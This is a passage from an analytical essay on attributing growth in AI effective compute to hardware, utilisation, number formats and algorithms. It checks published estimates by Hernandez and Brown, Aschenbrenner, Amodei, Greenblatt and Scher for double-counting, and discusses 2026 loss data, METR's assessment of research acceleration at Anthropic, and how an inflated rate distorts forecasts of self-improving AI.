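Naszodi's data show that the treatment of the interaction term can reverse a conclusion. The study estimates how much changes in people's preferences, as opposed to changes in the supply of educated partners, affected the share of couples with equal education. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, preferences alone lowered the share, but adding the interaction to their effect makes the total positive.

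An interaction line can leave much of the gain unassigned to any single factor. In the 16-fold example, it contains 47% of the logarithmic gain. It also becomes unwieldy with more factors, since five factors have 26 possible interactions. But it is the safest of the four rules for recording what happened, because anyone who later wants a different split can still calculate it.

**Assigning the joint gain to the scarce input** suits a forecast in which that input stops growing. If compute had been capped at its old level, the laboratory would have kept only the method's gain of 1.1 times and lost a factor of 14.5. If researchers had been scarce instead and had not developed the new method, the laboratory would have lost a factor of 4. Applying the rule therefore requires judging which input is scarce.

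A cap might also prevent researchers from finding the method, in which case compute would deserve the full 16. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make an assumption of this kind. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute that researchers use for experiments, and after a short adjustment:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental compute

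The constant λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Halving the growth of compute thus halves algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption behind this result contestable. It rules out a scenario in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster without more compute, so the model can't be used as evidence against that scenario.

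In an appendix, human researchers' labour is also an input to algorithmic progress. If compute and labour mattered equally and had grown at the same rate, halving only compute growth would reduce algorithmic progress by a quarter instead of a half. A forecast based on the scarce input therefore depends on the claim that no other input can replace it.

### A procedure for counting

Most errors arise before any joint gain needs dividing. The following steps catch them in order:

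1. Choose two dates, a target performance and one unit of input.
2. List every factor that changed between the dates.
3. Enter each gain once, as its value at the end divided by its value at the start.
4. Multiply the factors and compare the product with a total measured directly.
5. Divide any joint gain by the rule that fits the question, and give a range where the evidence doesn't settle the split.

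The performance target matters because efficiency gains can differ greatly between easy and hard tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Old models could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so nearly all the credit for reaching it goes to algorithms.

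The third step is to trace every reported speed-up to the factors on the list. A report that training is now 1.5 times faster might reflect higher utilisation, a shorter number format or a method that needs fewer operations. If the cause is already on the list, the analyst should use the speed-up to check those entries rather than count it as another factor.

Measuring the total gain directly is the best protection against unforeseen overlaps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the separately measured gains multiplied to more than the combined gain, so it kept the measured total and shrank the logarithm of each gain by the same proportion. A separately measured gain of 1.44, for example, became about 1.09. This removes the excess, but it assumes that every change overlaps with the others to the same degree. If one change had simply made another redundant, only the gains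 from those two should shrink.

Comparing the product of the factors with the total gain can't reveal double-counting if one factor is a residual. An analyst who calculates algorithmic efficiency by dividing the total gain by growth in compute will always find that the factors multiply to the total. The comparison requires a separate measurement of algorithmic efficiency, such as a test of the new method on its own.

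Outsiders rarely have all the measurements that a Shapley split needs. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) handles this by calculating the highest and lowest shares that fit the available results. In one example, lower tariffs seem to explain slightly more than lower firing costs, but the two ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

The same approach works for the 16-fold gain. Suppose nobody tested the new method at the old scale, but it probably did no harm there and helped no more than the 4-fold gain it gave at the new scale. Its gain at the old scale then lies between 1 and 4, so its Shapley factor lies between √(1 × 4) and √(4 × 4), or 2 and 4. Compute gets the remaining factor, from 8 down to 4. A single figure would suggest more precision than the data support.

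### One laboratory year

The invented example below combines most of the errors described so far. In January, a laboratory trains a model on 20,000 chips in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation. The laboratory then expands to 60,000 chips of the same type. Utilisation drops to 30%, and engineers bring it back to 40% by autumn.

Next, they switch to 4-bit arithmetic. This doubles peak FLOP/s, but the chips reach only 30% of peak, down from 40%, so they perform 2 × 30 / 40 = 1.5 times as many operations per second. Rounding errors make a 4-bit operation worth 0.8 of an 8-bit one. The laboratory also adopts a training method that halves the FLOP needed at its new scale. In December, it trains another model for as long as it did in January.

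An outside analyst reads about each improvement and multiplies the reported figures. The corrected account compares January with December and counts operations in whatever format the chips run.

| Factor | Naive account | Corrected account |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 3 | 3 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 2 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 1.33 (recovery from 30% to 40%) | 0.75 (from 40% in January to 30% in December) |
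| Reported speed-up from 4-bit arithmetic | 1.5 | Already in peak and utilisation |
| Value of a 4-bit operation | Left out | 0.8 |
| Training method | 2 | 2 |
| **Growth in effective compute** | **24** | **7.2** |

The naive total is 3.3 times too high. A factor of 1.33 comes from counting the recovery in utilisation but not the earlier fall. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from overstating the contribution of the number format, which the analyst enters as 2 × 1.5 = 3 when it is really 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2.

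To check the result, the laboratory can train a few small models with its January method in 8-bit arithmetic and extrapolate their scaling curve. Suppose the extrapolation shows that the January method would need about 7 times January's compute to match the December model. This is close to 7.2 and rules out 24, unless the extrapolation is badly wrong.

One joint gain remains, because the new method would have saved a factor of only 1.6 at January's scale, instead of 2. Depending on the order in which the changes are counted, the method contributes between 1.6 and 2, and the chips and number format together contribute between 4.5 and 3.6. The Shapley split is 1.8 and 4.0. The method's share of the logarithmic growth is between 24% and 35%. All four combinations are already known, so narrowing this range requires choosing which question to answer, not further measurement.

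Without any new chips, the laboratory's gain that year would have been near the lower end of the range. The cluster would not have grown, so utilisation would not have dropped and recovered. The number format would still have contributed a factor of 1.2, and the method a factor between 1.6 and 2, probably close to 1.6. Effective compute would therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.9, or 2.4 at most. An analyst who only divided the naive total of 24 by the threefold growth in chips would expect a factor of 8.

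## Published totals and forecasts, checked factor by factor

The laboratory in the last example can test its total by training a few small models. Readers of a published estimate can rarely do that, but they can check which factors the author multiplied, in which units and over which dates. None of the five widely quoted estimates below clearly double-counts in its original form. Two are efficiency rates not multiplied by any other factor, and these are the easiest to misuse.

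### Five published estimates

Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency, both measured in operations. Where OpenAI knew only how long the chips had run, it assumed a utilisation of about a third, which may have introduced some error into the compute series. But the efficiency factor contains no change in utilisation, so the total neither double-counts nor misallocates hardware gains. Multiplying the two factors is doubtful because they come from different tasks. The 25-fold gain is for image classifiers, while the largest run in the compute series trained AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and methods for Go may not have improved at the same rate.

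In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based a forecast on a similar product. He expects training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year, so effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. The efficiency rate is close to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which counts FLOP, so the units match.

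The essay also notes that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. Treated as an efficiency rate, that is at least three times the rate in the forecast. Aschenbrenner used it only as a sign that large gains are possible, and acknowledged that some of the fall comes from improvements specific to serving. His argument relies more on another price comparison. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at its release as GPT-3 had, from which he infers that algorithms supplied perhaps half of the growth in effective compute between the two. Newer chips and a different margin could also have held the price down, so this calculation probably attributes some hardware gains to algorithms. That error would change how the total is split but not the total itself, and the forecast does not depend on the calculation.

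Aschenbrenner treats "unhobbling", such as teaching a model to reason step by step, as a third source of progress outside the product, which is consistent with an efficiency rate based on loss. A reader who swaps in a newer rate based on benchmarks, such as Anson Ho's 10-fold a year, should not also add unhobbling, because the benchmark scores already include much of it.

Dario Amodei's estimate of a fourfold yearly gain comes from his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He starts from 1.68 a year, which is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, notes that it leaves out efficiency and hardware, and guesses that the figure is now about 4. He describes a twofold gain as getting a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million, and adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. If the 4 is a gain per dollar, it should be multiplied by growth in spending,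 not growth in compute. Epoch AI's yearly growth rates for frontier training are 3.5 for cost and 5 for compute, which would give products of 14 and 20, and the 20 would count cheaper hardware twice. But the 4 might instead cover only better methods and better use of existing chips, and the essay's wording doesn't settle which. Amodei did not multiply the 4 by growth in compute himself, so any double-counting would come from readers who do.

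Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research multiplied a 4.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms by 3.5-fold growth in training compute to get 16-fold growth in effective compute. For the first factor, Greenblatt started with Epoch AI's rate of about 3 for reaching a fixed loss, then raised it to 4.5 because reinforcement learning and better data can improve a model's practical skills without lowering its loss. The result is a best guess, made by eyeballing the gains from extra compute and comparing them with the progress that seemed algorithmic. With a rate of 3, the total would be 10.5.

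Greenblatt's list of algorithmic improvements includes better utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic. Whether the total counts these gains twice depends on the compute factor, which Greenblatt derives in two ways. The first uses spending and FLOP per dollar. If those figures rest on chip specifications in one number format, the compute factor includes neither gain, and counting both under algorithms gives the right total. The second starts from Epoch AI's 4.5-fold trend in training compute and lowers it, mainly because training runs will probably stop getting longer. That trend measures operations performed, so it already includes both gains. Removing a utilisation trend of 1.1 a year would reduce the total from 16 to about 14. In a year when the developer also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and gained the 1.46-fold speed-up seen on the H100, removing both gains would reduce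 the total to about 10. The overlap may well be smaller, since Greenblatt did not calculate the algorithmic factor by multiplying the items on the list.

Greenblatt guesses that reinforcement learning for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training. He measures compute in H100-equivalent chip time because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. An analyst who entered his guess in a FLOP series would therefore overstate the growth in training compute.

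Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate of the five. For each of several capability levels, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a trend to them. The median trend is a 16-fold reduction in training compute a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. Both figures measure compute in FLOP, so they exclude hardware gains except where the compute estimates are wrong. They include gains from distillation but leave out the teacher model's compute.

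Scher calls this catch-up progress because it describes how little compute developers need to reach a capability level that someone else has already reached. Multiplying it by growth in frontier compute would treat it as progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from.

| Estimate | Factors | Units and dates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million | FLOP for both, 2012–2018 | Neither error |
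| Aschenbrenner | 3.2 × 3.2 = 10 a year | FLOP for both, extended to 2027 | Neither error in the forecast; probable misallocation in the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-4 prices |
| Amodei | 4 a year, not multiplied | Possibly dollars, early 2025 | Cannot be judged |
| Greenblatt | 4.5 × 3.5 = 16 a year | Efficiency includes utilisation and format; compute is peak capacity or FLOP, 2025 | Sound with peak capacity, some double-counting with FLOP |
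| Scher | 16 to 60 a year, not multiplied | FLOP, 2023–2025 | Neither error as a catch-up rate |

The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues (2025) allows a rough check on the published totals, because it gives a total without multiplying separate factors together. At its average slope of 0.168, producing the yearly rise of 0.55 units in frontier capability through compute alone would have taken e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times as much compute each year. The slopes of single LLaMA families give totals from 16 to 98. Greenblatt's total of 16 is at the bottom of this range, so it does not look inflated. If compute grows fivefold a year, Scher's rates would give totals of 80, which is near the top of the range, and 300, which is far above it.

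### The loss records of 2026

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have finished pre-training but not reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

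Loss on a fixed text reflects the total effect of everything that changed in pre-training. It falls when a developer uses more compute or better methods, and also when the training text comes to resemble the test text more closely. The power law for loss and compute shows how large the combined change must have been:

yearly fall in loss ≈ α × ln(G) × (L − E)

G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, and L − E is the part of the loss that more compute can still remove. That part shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast, ln(G) must increase more than sevenfold, unless α or E also changes.

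The value of L − E is unknown. As an illustration, if it was 0.6 in February 2026 and α is 0.09, roughly the steepness the Gundlach team measured for small Transformers, the earlier trend corresponds to effective compute growing only about 1.5-fold a year. If the later trend held for nine months, it lowered the loss by 0.12, which under the same assumptions would take about 12 times as much effective compute. A smaller L − E would raise both compute figures.

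The 12-fold gain would include the growth in training compute. Better methods and data contributed a factor of 1.2 if OpenAI's runs became 10 times larger over those months, or a factor of 6 if the runs only doubled. An analyst who treated the whole 12-fold gain as algorithmic progress and multiplied it by growth in compute would count the larger runs twice.

The earlier rate is far below the published totals. One reason may be that much of the progress before 2026 came from reinforcement learning, which base-model loss does not measure. Another possible reason, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI's pre-training had stalled. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, until a model known as Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition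 at once. gw argues that after OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, it could apply the methods it had accumulated and use its idle capacity for larger runs in a few quick steps. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

If the gains are spread over the period in which researchers may have made them, the annual rate is 2.7 times the old rate instead of 7.1. Two years at the old rate lowered the loss by 0.044, and nine months at the new rate would lower it by 0.117, which makes 0.161 over two and three-quarter years, or 0.059 a year. The data would then be weak evidence that research itself sped up in 2026. The factors can also cover different dates. An analyst who measures compute by the chips a company owns would have recorded the growth in 2024 and 2025, when the chips arrived, and would attribute the late fall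 in loss to algorithms.

Broader measures of capability complicate both readings. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while base-model loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over the years. The researchers present this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

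Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to set common limits on development, but listed drawbacks. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch index with almost no change in loss. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account of a stall at OpenAI. But the companies tested their models on different text, so the slopes are not directly comparable.

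Knowing each model's training compute would help most in separating the causes. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against FLOP as the earlier ones, larger runs explain the break. If their loss is lower than that curve predicts, the gain from methods and data can be measured as the extra FLOP the older models would have needed to match it. Two more training runs, one with the old recipe at the new scale and one with the new recipe at the old scale, would show any additional gain from combining the new recipe with the new scale. To test for a stall, outsiders would also need to know when OpenAI acquired the capacity and when its researchers developed the methods.

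### What made Anthropic's research faster

Dividing a faster rate of research among its causes raises the same difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration,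 and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, which applies only if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

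Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Anthropic calls its improvements in method compute multipliers. If effective compute grows twice as fast and training compute keeps its old pace, the multipliers must speed up by more than a factor of two. Let m be their usual share of logarithmic growth:

speed-up of the multipliers = 1 + 1/m

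Greenblatt's factors of 4.5 and 3.5 give m = 0.55 and a speed-up of 2.8. Cotra estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 and widens this to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research advances, and notes that Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

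The squaring assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but that is a different input from the compute for testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers K times as productive, each additional experiment becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. If extra compute costs the same per unit as before, the company gains most by also using K times as much experiment compute. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and compute accounts for 45% of the logarithmic gain. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) splits METR's 80% in this ratio, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI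 and 36% to experiment compute, with the other 20% still unexplained.

The estimate of how much AI helps researchers also depends on the assumption about compute. For a 2.8-fold speed-up, researchers need to be only 2.8 times as productive if experiment compute grew in step with their productivity. If it did not, they need to be 2.8^(1/0.55), or 6.5, times as productive under this formula.

Tadepalli's result assumes that the cost of compute stays the same, which is probably false. A company that wants more experiments must buy chips or take them away from training and from serving customers. By Tadepalli's calculation, though, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust, but for AI's share to be 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli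 finds that hard to believe of a company for which dividing up compute is a central decision. Interviews lend some support. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Still, all this is an argument about what Anthropic had reason to do, not a measurement of what it did.

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right, because they answer different questions. Without AI's help, Anthropic would have had no reason to expand its experiments so much. Removing AI would therefore remove both AI's direct contribution and the gain from extra experiment compute, so AI deserves the full 80%. If a regulator had held experiment compute to its old growth rate, only AI's direct contribution would have remained, and the 44% is the better guide. Tadepalli has the second case in mind and concludes that the result favours rules that restrict research compute. Adding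 36% for experiment compute to METR's 80% would count that 36% twice and explain 116% of the acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page opened in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have arrived later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Progress at the frontier of the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Nobody attributes the first speedup to AI doing research, because the models of 2024 were not good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why the second should need a different explanation.

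Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the premise that reinforcement learning can produce a break of this size. The researchers tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models' results on four measures of capability. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, and the reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a machine-learning benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Other changes, including more compute per answer, came at the same time as reasoning, so the study does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

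METR's finding about training compute does not rule this explanation out. Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold in a year, as it did the year before, while the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold, although total compute grows no faster than before. The gain is real, but it comes from dividing compute differently, and the share can never rise tenfold again. METR saw data on training compute for each stage and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI. That counts against the explanation, though outsiders cannot judge how strongly. The apparent acceleration in Anthropic's loss also counts against it, since reinforcement learning hardly changes loss.

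The form of the speed-up is also in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump with the release of Mythos, its largest model, and no lasting change in pace, but thinks unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. A forecaster should extend the steeper slope but not the jump. dprkay also suggests hiring as a possible cause, since two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, one as the biggest factor.

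| Explanation | Main premise | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help (METR) | AI greatly raised researchers' output | The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Experiment compute (Tadepalli) | Anthropic expanded experiments in step with AI's help | Experiment compute before and after October 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning (nostalgebraist) | Anthropic scaled it up later than OpenAI did | Training compute for each stage |
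| Hiring (dprkay) | Research staff grew faster than before | Number and experience of researchers |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company allocated its compute at one point in time. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require Anthropic to publish the same measurement for earlier dates, because the argument is about a change in growth.

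### What an inflated rate does to a forecast

Double-counting makes forecast dates too early. At Greenblatt's rate of 16-fold a year (15.75 before rounding), effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude in 4.2 years. If the efficiency rate included 1.5-fold gains a year that were already in the compute series, true growth would be 10.5-fold a year and the same increase would take 4.9 years, almost nine months longer. After four years, the forecast would be 61,500-fold growth when the true figure was 12,200-fold. If the overlap were only 1.1-fold a year, the forecast would be about two months too early, a small error compared with the uncertainty in the efficiency rate itself.

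Forecasts of AI that improves itself are more sensitive, because they depend on a feedback parameter, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The growth rates are logarithmic, and research inputs are the labour and compute used to find better methods. The ratio λ/β in the model by Whitfill and colleagues plays the same role as r. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency roughly doubles how much research those chips can do. If r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. This assumes that research can speed up without more compute for experiments.

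In a simple model, efficiency grows as cumulative research to the power r, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If research inputs triple every year and better methods make training 2.5 times as efficient every year, r = ln 2.5 / ln 3 = 0.83. An analyst who also includes a 1.4-fold gain from utilisation and number formats records an efficiency gain of 3.5 and gets r = ln 3.5 / ln 3 = 1.14. With the correct value, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so if the first takes six months, the tenth takes about 21. The inflated value makes each doubling 8% shorter instead, and the tenth takes less than three months.

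Assigning a gain to the wrong factor is enough to inflate r, even if nothing is counted twice. An analyst who counts the 1.4-fold gain under algorithms instead of compute still gets the right total. But the resulting r is too high, because r should describe sustained feedback, and gains from number formats and utilisation run out.

Errors in estimating research inputs matter as much. If inputs in the example really grew fourfold because the company also expanded its experiments, even the inflated efficiency gain of 3.5 gives an r of only 0.90. Tadepalli's argument therefore affects both forecasts and how past progress is attributed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes that anyone who accepts that progress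 has sped up must think at least one stage is stronger than before, unless inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Davidson raised the estimate for the first stage most and now considers accelerating progress more likely, but still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent it.
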